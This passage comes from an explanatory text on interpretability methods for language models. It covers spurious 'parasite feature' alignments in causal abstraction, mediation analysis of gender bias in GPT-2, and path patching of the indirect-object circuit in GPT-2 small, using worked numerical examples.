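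This is probably because the network had mapped many inputs very close together. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same comparison results were about 45 times closer than the closest pairs with different results. The first object's identity could still be recovered in principle, but not by a map of that size. The danger is therefore smaller than the theorem implies for variables that a network has almost discarded.

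### Three replies to the dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call their result the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss a variable that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map will lead them to find variables that it does not use. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments give this some support. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to solve the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training, but the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition behind this restriction but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps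 sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too.

Another reply is to require that the map generalise. In the names task, the flexible map's IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different sets of names. The earlier perfect scores also came from new sentences, but those used names seen in training. The test data therefore has to differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised, which holding back random examples doesn't ensure. In the Alpaca study, too, changing the prompts showed that the alignment with an untrained model didn't generalise.

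A researcher can also state which kind of encoding the analysis assumes, mainly whether each variable has its own neurons, occupies a linear subspace, or may be encoded in any way. The conclusion then becomes conditional, for example that the network follows this algorithm if it encodes its variables linearly. This is more honest, but the assumption remains untested, and the same experiment can't confirm it. Researchers who train probes had a similar debate earlier about how complex a probe could be before it learned the task instead of reading the answer from the network. They proposed several ways to penalise or control for complexity but never settled on one.

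The practical advice for most researchers would be to use rotations and test them on changed prompts, assuming linear maps are reasonably safe.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) had already given some reason to doubt this. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they studied patching along chosen directions, the kind of swap that DAS makes, and described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise even with a single direction.

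Suppose, for example, that an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, so it normally has no influence, but pushing it below −0.5 would change the answer. The base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (−1, 0).

Copying either coordinate alone doesn't change the answer, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 in both runs. But swapping along the diagonal between them moves the base to (0, −1), which does change the answer. The swap uses a difference in the ignored first coordinate to activate the normally dormant second one, so the diagonal wrongly appears to be where the network holds the feature. Makelov and colleagues show that subspaces with more than one dimension can have the same problem.

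Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that an intervention isn't inherently wrong just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. According to the summary of this reply in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a real variable can lie at an angle to those directions, so intervening on it also moves the activation partly along them. Geiger is an author of both papers.

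In the tiny network from the previous section, the output depends only on h₁ + h₂, so changes along (1, −1) don't affect it. The direction that holds x₁ is (0.94, 0.34), which equals 0.64 × (1, 1) + 0.30 × (1, −1). This direction is correct by construction, even though its component along (1, −1) is nearly half as large as its component along (1, 1). A test that rejected every alignment with a component that doesn't affect the output would therefore reject this one.

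This seems a good reply as far as it goes. It means that critics need some other ground for calling an alignment spurious.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects correctly, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every input. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined "variable" between prompts then makes the subject's gender determine whether the verb is singular or plural, which is neither a rule of English nor something the model does.

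This doesn't require an artificial neuron in real models, because they already contain many directions that separate inputs by some property. The definition involves two directions.

A *discriminative direction* separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that don't. Every input with the feature has a value above a positive threshold along the direction, and every input without it has a value below the corresponding negative threshold.

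Pushing the activations far enough along a *steering direction* always produces one of two answers, depending on which way they are pushed.

A *parasite feature* is a variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the two are causally independent in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that "causally independent" is hard to define. They suggest that two directions should usually count as independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction's thresholds lie. This informal definition is the weakest part of the proposal, because a researcher has to know something about the task or the model before calling a feature parasitic.

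Their theorem covers invertible linear maps, which can stretch and skew activation space as well as rotate it. It has three assumptions. There must be a steering direction for the output, and there must be a discriminative direction for the feature. The third assumption is about distances:

gap / spread > (reach + steering threshold) / (2 × discriminative threshold)

Here, *gap* is the shortest distance from any input to a steering threshold, *spread* is the largest difference between two inputs in the same group along the discriminative direction, and *reach* is the largest distance of any input from zero along the steering direction. The inputs in each group must be close together compared with how far they can move before the answer changes, and the two directions must not be parallel. If these conditions hold, some linear map makes the network pass the causal abstraction test for an algorithm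 in which the feature controls the output, whether or not the network itself connects the two.

### The geometry in two dimensions

The carry in addition gives a simple numerical example. Let the first coordinate be the discriminative direction, with prompts that need a carry at 1 and prompts that don't at −1. Let the second be the steering direction, where all prompts start at 0. The model's answer goes up by 10 if the second coordinate is above 1 and down by 10 if it is below −1.

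A linear map can read the difference between two runs along one direction and write it along another:

h′ = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) w

Let *r* be (1, 0), so the swap reads only the carry, and let *w* be (1, 1), so it writes to both coordinates.

| Base prompt | Starts at | Source prompt | Moves to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 (carry) | (1, 0) | 18 + 11 (no carry) | (−1, −2) | 81 instead of 91 |
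| 18 + 11 (no carry) | (−1, 0) | 27 + 64 (carry) | (1, 2) | 39 instead of 29 |
| 27 + 64 (carry) | (1, 0) | 35 + 48 (carry) | (1, 0) | 91, unchanged |

These are exactly the answers the schoolbook algorithm predicts when someone changes the carry. Yet in this picture the steering coordinate is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so the model cannot be using it to add the carry. The third assumption allows for some variation within a group. If the prompts in a group differed by up to 0.2 along the first coordinate, a swap between them would move the steering coordinate by up to 0.2, well short of the threshold.

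A rotation is more limited, because it has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the difference. The best single direction here is the diagonal, along which a rotation moves 27 + 64 from (1, 0) to (0, −1). That reaches the threshold but doesn't cross it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem showing that rotations can still give high scores without the mechanism, but its conditions are stricter, which makes rotations safer than general linear maps. The two groups must be further apart along the discriminative direction, and the inputs within each group must not vary too much along either direction.

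If the model did use this feature, one direction would both separate the prompts and determine the answer, so each prompt would start in the region that produces its own answer. A swap would then move the base into the region where prompts from the source's group already lie.

### Subject gender and verb number in Pythia

To see whether real models have this geometry, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made up a rule that no competent model should follow, in which the verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is", and "The woman next to the counter" to "are".

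They used pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, and changed its activations at the last token of the subject. Their alignment map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the whole activation vector, applied an invertible linear transformation to just two of the rotated coordinates, and then swapped one of those two. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones.

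The map found a "variable" through which the subject's gender controlled the number of the verb, with strong effects across layers. Rotations alone had a weaker effect in pythia-1b, but in GPT-2 medium they did slightly better than the more flexible map. At its best layer, the rotation changed the odds between singular and plural verbs about twelvefold. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether this means rotations find parasite features in GPT-2 medium. If they do, restricting the map to rotations does not prevent it from finding such features in that model.

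The researchers then plotted the two coordinates, moved prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each. The masculine and feminine prompts formed separate groups along one diagonal, and singular and plural outputs separated along the other. This is the pattern expected of a parasite feature, in which the direction that identifies the input is at right angles to the one that controls the output.

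As a control, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform. In that plot, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs, and a single direction could both separate the prompts and change the verb. This shows that the right angle in the other plot was not simply a result of how they drew it. Still, the control covers only one faithful feature, and others may look less tidy.

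A further experiment makes generalisation look less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then judged the sentiment. The map learned to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, but swapping topics still made the target judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. New vocabulary had revealed the failure of the lookup maps on untrained models, but a parasite feature can pass the same test because both directions it joins may also apply to new words.

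### The carry digit in Llama

The spurious gender variable is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. A spurious variable is more worrying when it matches a reasonable hypothesis. One example is the carry in two-digit addition, a task from the interpretability benchmark MIB. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of the problems correctly, but earlier researchers could not find the carry in the model using rotations.

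Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their slightly more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Swaps like those in the table usually had the predicted effect. From IIA alone, a researcher might have concluded that the map had found the carry and that rotations had been too restrictive to find it.

Three further results suggest otherwise. The plot at layer 20, where the map worked best, resembled the one for gender and verb number. Prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and the changes of +10 and −10 lay along the other.

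The researchers also trained new maps so that changing the carry would add or subtract the wrong amount, *n* instead of 10, for every *n* from 1 to 9. With *n* = 3, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible method of addition does this, but the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every *n*. This is probably the most damaging result, since a search that finds a carry worth 3 as readily as a carry worth 10 provides very little evidence for the carry worth 10.

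Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. If the model used this subspace to add, accuracy should have dropped substantially, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. So the chosen subspace mattered slightly more than a random one, but the model could add almost perfectly without it.

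Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that a small drop is strong evidence that the subspace is unused, but not proof, because other parts of a language model can compensate when a component is disabled. The model may also have a genuine carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form. Their case against this particular alignment rests on the three results together, and the test with wrong amounts does not depend on ablation.

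Parasite features also change the argument between Makelov and Wu. Critics objected to the original illusion because the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. A parasite feature can use a direction that the model depends on for another purpose, so the reply about ignored directions doesn't apply. Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. They object that the map connects two things that the model keeps separate. This objection is better but harder to establish, because someone has to show that the model does keep them separate.

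### Unusual activations and competing alignments

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study this problem by examining the activations that a swap produces. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a swap can activate directions that are inactive when the model runs normally. Grant and colleagues call the resulting activations divergent representations. Some are harmless because the change is confined to directions that don't affect later layers, but others are pernicious because they trigger computations that the model would not otherwise perform on such inputs.

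In the table above, the swaps produced (−1, −2) and (1, 2), although every ordinary prompt lay at (−1, 0) or (1, 0). A researcher who compared activations after swaps with ordinary ones would easily see the difference. But this comparison can miss a parasite feature if the steering direction is also active on other inputs, because the swap can then produce a state that is normal for the model but never arises from these prompts. For gender and verb number, the altered state might resemble the one produced by an ordinary sentence with a plural subject.

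A separate problem, called non-identifiability, is that successful alignments need not be unique. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several different subspaces. A high IIA therefore does not rule out untested rival explanations. Either problem can occur without the other, since an algorithm might have only one alignment and that alignment might still be parasitic. But parasite features make non-identifiability worse, because every suitable pair of directions adds another alignment that passes. For example, the maps that made a carry worth anything from 1 to 9 all passed, although they are incompatible accounts of the same model.

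### Controls for an alignment study

The first precaution is to choose the family of maps in advance and explain why the network should encode the variable in a form those maps can find. If rotations fail, it is reasonable to try a more flexible family, but the score then needs a new baseline, because the same score is weaker evidence when the map has more freedom. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network provides that baseline, since no score reached there can be due to anything the model learned.

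Comparison with an untrained copy of the model is better for detecting lookup tables than for detecting parasite features. A parasite feature depends on a direction that reliably controls the answer, and a model may acquire that direction only through training. Tests on changed inputs are also better for detecting lookup tables. Every study should include them, but the parasite feature in the sentiment task passed them.

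Nonsense targets provide the missing control. The researcher keeps the same prompts, layer and type of map, but trains the map to produce an effect that the model could not plausibly implement. This target should be about as difficult as the real one, because an impossible task would make the real result look better than it is. If the nonsense target scores nearly as high, the researcher should give the original IIA little weight. The control takes little compute by the standards of the field, as one training run for the addition task took 95 minutes on a single GPU.

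Researchers can also check where activations from ordinary prompts lie before any swap, and whether swaps move them outside the model's normal range. A plot is enough when the map uses two dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, researchers can still remove the subspace and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size. A large drop would suggest that the model needs something in the subspace, though not necessarily the proposed variable. A negligible drop should count against the alignment unless there is independent evidence that the model compensates for the removal.

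The Alpaca study did fairly well by these standards, since it changed the prompts and included an untrained control. The low scores of two algorithms are also partial evidence that the search did not accept everything. But the search gave each variable hundreds of coordinates, which leaves more room for accidental connections than a single direction does. One could test for such connections with a nonsense target, for example by trying to find a rotation that makes the last digit of the price decide whether Alpaca answers "yes".

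## Direct and indirect effects: gender bias in GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. To apply it to a network, researchers need only a component and a measure of the output. They don't have to propose an algorithm or say what the component's value means, both of which causal abstraction requires.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including whatever the aspirin contributes. A manufacturer who wants to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

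We can isolate the drug's direct effect by fixing everyone's aspirin at the same dose and varying only the drug. This doesn't work for the indirect effect, because fixing a variable can't stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl instead proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they *would have taken* if they had received it. Any change in health must then come from the change in aspirin.

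### Three effects and a confusing name

Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the outcome under treatment a when the mediator M has the value it would have under a′. Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), the ordinary outcome under a. In the example, a is taking the drug, a′ is not taking it, and M is the amount of aspirin.

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
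natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE and NIE both measure an indirect effect, PIE by changing the mediator in an untreated patient and NIE by changing it in a treated one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect is a full recovery. The direct effect is zero because the drug doesn't work without aspirin, and PIE is zero because giving an untreated patient aspirin has no effect. NIE is a full recovery because taking the aspirin away from a treated patient prevents the recovery.

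The direct effect and NIE always add up to the total effect, because Y(a, M(a′)) cancels. Pearl shows that the direct effect and PIE also add up to the total effect in linear models, but they need not in general.

Some authors use the name "natural indirect effect" for one of these quantities, and some for the other. Pearl uses it for Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), as do many papers on language models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) and the definitions above follow a convention from epidemiology, in which that quantity is the PIE.

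### Noising and denoising

In a network, a is usually the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. With this choice, denoising, which copies a clean value into the corrupted run, computes PIE, and noising, which does the reverse, computes NIE. Zero and mean ablation compute neither, because the value they insert doesn't come from a second prompt.

A component's PIE and NIE can differ greatly, as in the imaginary circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda in which A and B feed into C. A has a PIE of zero and a large NIE when C needs both inputs, but a large PIE and an NIE of zero when either input is enough.

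### "The nurse said that"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They wanted to find out which parts of GPT-2 lead it to associate professions with men or women.

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues treat the change from "nurse" to "man" as the treatment and divide each effect by the original ratio, because the ratios vary greatly between sentences. The total effect is then

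(13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 ≈ 92.6

To split this effect into direct and indirect parts, they record a neuron's value at the word "man" and copy it into the run on "nurse", or copy the "nurse" value into the run on "man". The table below adds made-up results for a neuron whose "man" value doubles the ratio in either run. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio, which equals the logit difference between "he" and "she".

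| Prompt | Neuron's value from | Notation | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | "nurse" | Y(a′) | 0.14 | −1.97 |
| "nurse" | "man" | Y(a′, M(a)) | 0.28 (made up) | −1.27 |
| "man" | "nurse" | Y(a, M(a′)) | 6.55 (made up) | 1.88 |
| "man" | "man" | Y(a) | 13.1 | 2.57 |

On Vig and colleagues' scale, this neuron's PIE is (0.28 − 0.14) / 0.14 = 1, about 1% of the total effect, and its NIE is (13.1 − 6.55) / 0.14 ≈ 47, about half. In logits, the neuron contributes about 0.7 in both runs, or 15% of the total. So the choice of output scale alone can create a large gap between NIE and PIE.

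Vig and colleagues call their indirect effect NIE, but they copy the "man" value into the "nurse" run, so it is PIE in the terms used here. A researcher who called "nurse" the clean prompt and "man" the corrupted one would describe the same swap as noising. The effect would have the same size but the opposite sign, because it would now be the effect of changing "man" to "nurse". Anyone reporting an indirect effect therefore has to state which prompt is the treatment.

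The total effect is also a questionable measure of bias. An unbiased model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", but should still give "he" a higher probability after "The man said that". If its ratios of "he" to "she" were 1 and 13.1, its total effect would be about 12. So some of what the method traces in GPT-2 is ordinary knowledge that "man" goes with "he".

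### Models, sentences and size

Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2. For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences like the one about the nurse.

To study attention heads, the researchers used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities changed. The mediators were each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

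| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

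The numbers are average total effects, which mostly grow with model size on the two pronoun sets. On the professions, there is no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. Larger models may also be better at working out whom a pronoun refers to, and a model that can't do this has little opportunity to show a stereotype in these sentences.

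The pronoun results come from a filtered set of sentences. The researchers removed those with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, the effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12 for GPT-2 small and from 0.12 to 0.01 for the distilled model, but it still increases with model size.

### A few heads and a few neurons

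On Winobias, changing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect on gender bias as changing all 144. Vig and colleagues chose the heads one at a time, each time adding the one that increased the effect most, and the first six were in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated this way in an untrained model. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, though, so they may partly cancel each other out rather than each having no effect.

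The three heads with the largest effects had different attention patterns. On one example, the first attended to the profession that fits the stereotype, the second to the words just after it, and the third to the other profession. Earlier work had linked the first head to finding what a pronoun refers to. These heads may therefore help the model interpret pronouns in general, so disabling them to reduce bias could also make the model worse at sentences without any stereotype.

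Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embedding or the first layer, which is unsurprising because the two prompts differ in a single word and the researchers changed neurons at that word's position.

In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other. Much of this gap could arise because effects are measured as proportional changes in a ratio. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects are 0.6 each and add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 110, an effect of 109. In logits, each neuron adds 0.47 whatever the others do. For attention heads, whose effects are much smaller, the scale matters less, and the sum of the separate effects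 was within about 11% of the joint effect.

Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other measures of bias. The same heads and layers tended to stand out, though less sharply. The main patterns also held in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

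They were surprised that the direct effect and PIE of individual heads added up to roughly the total effect, as they would in a linear model. This happens when NIE and PIE are nearly equal. To check this, they plotted one against the other and found a slope of 1.04, with one explaining 78% of the variation in the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues think the two agree because changing "she" to "he" in the prompts moves the activations so little that the rest of the network responds almost linearly.

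NIE and PIE differ by the interaction effect, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. When all of GPT-2 small's heads were ranked by NIE and again by PIE, the rank correlation was only 0.603 on a gender-bias task, compared with 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. A rank correlation gives unimportant heads as much weight as important ones, so the two rankings could agree more closely on the top heads than they do overall.

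### Counterfactuals that can be computed

In a drug trial, nobody can observe Y(a, M(a′)) for a patient. The experimenter would have to know how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug as if the first test had never happened. Statisticians therefore estimate averages and rely on assumptions. One of Pearl's assumptions is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, how much aspirin they would take without the drug is unrelated to how they would respond to each combination of drug and aspirin. A trial can't check this directly, because it concerns what the same patient would do under two different treatments.

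A network keeps no state between runs, so researchers can use activation patching to compute Y(a, M(a′)) exactly for a given pair of prompts. The results are statistically uncertain only when researchers generalise to other prompts. Researchers can also compute effects along chosen connections, including some effects that can't be estimated from data on people even when there are no hidden common causes.

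The result can be hard to interpret even when it is computed exactly. Running the network on "nurse" with one activation taken from a run on "man" puts it in a state that perhaps no ordinary prompt produces. The swaps in alignment studies had the same problem. When one head passes information to another, the same effect can pass through both, which is another reason the shares need not add up to 100%.

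The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and corrupted the subject of each sentence by substituting another subject or by adding random noise to its embedding. The peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike any they usually receive.

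### How researchers use the method now

Vig and colleagues' findings are now mostly of historical interest. They describe small models from 2019 and earlier, and there is little reason to expect the same layers or proportions in current models. But their procedure became a standard tool, known as activation patching.

Later studies often patch a head's whole output instead of its attention weights, and many measure the logit difference instead of a ratio of probabilities. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance, so many recent studies report NIE instead of the PIE that Vig and colleagues reported.

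Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLP layers and finally to individual connections. Testing every component separately is slow in a large model, so researchers may use a faster approximation called attribution patching to decide where to look first.

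## Effects along single paths: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Patching a whole head can't show which later heads its effect passes through, so researchers also patch single connections. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method to trace how GPT-2 small predicts which of two names should come next in a sentence. Statisticians had already defined the kind of effect they measured.

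### Four paths from a drug to survival

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the example of AZT, an HIV drug with harsh side effects. In their graph, AZT affects a patient's survival along four paths:

- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

Suppose we want to know how well AZT would work if it didn't change how many antibiotics patients take. We block the connection from antibiotics to survival and leave the others open. Blocking doesn't mean setting the antibiotics to zero. Survival instead responds to the antibiotics the patient would have taken without AZT. The path-specific effect is the total effect of AZT in this altered model:

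effect = S(AZT, P(AZT), B(P(no AZT)), K(AZT)) − S(no AZT)

S is survival, P is pneumonia, B is antibiotics and K is painkillers.

Pneumonia appears in the formula with two different values. Its direct effect on survival uses the value it would have if the patient had taken AZT, while its effect on the antibiotics uses the value it would have if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the treatment reaches along an open path and that has both an open and a blocked path to the outcome.

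They prove that experiments can't determine the path-specific effect, even on average, when there is a recanting witness. The proof uses two imaginary populations, which we can illustrate with pneumonia. In both, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. In one population, the drug causes pneumonia in a third of patients and makes no difference to the rest. In the other, it causes pneumonia in two thirds and prevents it in the other third. Every trial gives the same results in both populations, but the path-specific effects can differ because their formula depends on whether each patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient would get it without.

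Blocking the connection from painkillers to survival causes no such problem. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can block the connection from AZT to headaches instead, and no variable then needs two values. The problem also doesn't arise in linear models. It remains for other data on people, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that estimating some of these effects still requires stronger assumptions.

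### Two values for the same component

In a transformer, almost any component can be a recanting witness, because every later layer reads the residual stream to which components such as attention heads add their output. If a researcher opens the connection from a head to one later component and blocks the rest, the head must have two values at once, one for the open connection and another for the blocked ones. The exceptions are the last components before the output, which have only one route to it.

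Here, though, the researcher can get both values by running the network on both prompts and saving the head's output each time. They then give each later component whichever output the path requires. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by copying every shared component, so that each component reading from it has its own copy. Each path then starts from a separate copy of the input.

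A made-up network with two layers shows how this works. The first layer doubles the input *x* and adds the result to the stream, which becomes 3*x*. The second layer squares the stream and adds the result. An input of 1 gives 3 + 9 = 12, and an input of 2 gives 6 + 36 = 42, so the total effect of changing the input from 1 to 2 is 30. We can also send the 2 along one path at a time.

| Path that carries the 2 | Second layer's output | Stream before the second layer, as the output receives it | Total | Effect |
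|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → output | (2 + 1)² = 9 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Input → first layer → output | (2 + 1)² = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Input → second layer → output | (2 + 2)² = 16 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 19 | 7 |
| Input → first layer → second layer → output | (4 + 1)² = 25 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 28 | 16 |

In the last row, the first layer sends 4 to the second layer and 2 to the output. The four effects add up to 26, not 30, because squaring gives an extra 4 when both parts of the second layer's input change together.

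The number of paths doubles with each layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has about 17 million paths even before splitting the attention layers into heads. Researchers therefore usually test one connection at a time.

### Path patching in four runs

A typical prompt in Wang and colleagues' study is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The corrupted prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Tom and Ruth. Because no name is repeated, nothing indicates who gets the drink.

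An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream. The *query* at the current position and the *keys* at earlier positions determine where the head attends, and the *values* determine what it copies from there. A head can therefore influence a later head by changing where the later head attends or what it copies.

Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 affects the answer through the query of head 9.9. (The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.) Head 8.6 is the sender, and the query of 9.9 is the receiver. Path patching takes four runs:

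1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output from run 1 and every other head frozen at its output from run 2. Recompute the MLP layers and the steps that rescale the stream. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute from this stream.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, replacing only the query of head 9.9 with the saved one. Recompute everything after it and read off the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

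In run 4, the sender has its normal value, so every component except the receiver gets its normal input from the sender. If the logit difference falls under this form of noising, the connection from 8.6 to the query of 9.9 matters for the answer.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 removes any route that goes through them. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLP layers, so what they call a direct effect includes routes through MLPs. For each measurement, they averaged the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

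### Working backwards from the answer

On 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply.

These three heads attend mainly to "Mary". To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights and checked which tokens the output made most likely. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 *raised* the logit difference. These two heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but make them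 less likely, perhaps to limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the researchers used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver. This identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from the last word to the second "John". Patching all four connections together made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called these heads S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John).

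An S-inhibition head could pass on which name or which position to avoid. The researchers made sentences that reversed one kind of information and kept the other, then patched the four heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run.

| Name to avoid | Position to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
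| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Both kinds matter, but position matters more. Reversing it alone is enough to make the model prefer "John".

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching to their values identified two kinds of head at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the same word, and induction heads attend to the word after that occurrence. Induction heads usually help the model continue repeated text by predicting "B" after "A B … A", but here they help locate the first "John". They rely on previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came just before.

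Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences with a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different name but the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. So these heads seem to supply the position and very little information about the name.

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. The threshold for inclusion was arbitrary, and the eight don't all behave alike. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

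| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the preceding token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Find the earlier "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Find the word after the earlier "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Make the name they attend to less likely |
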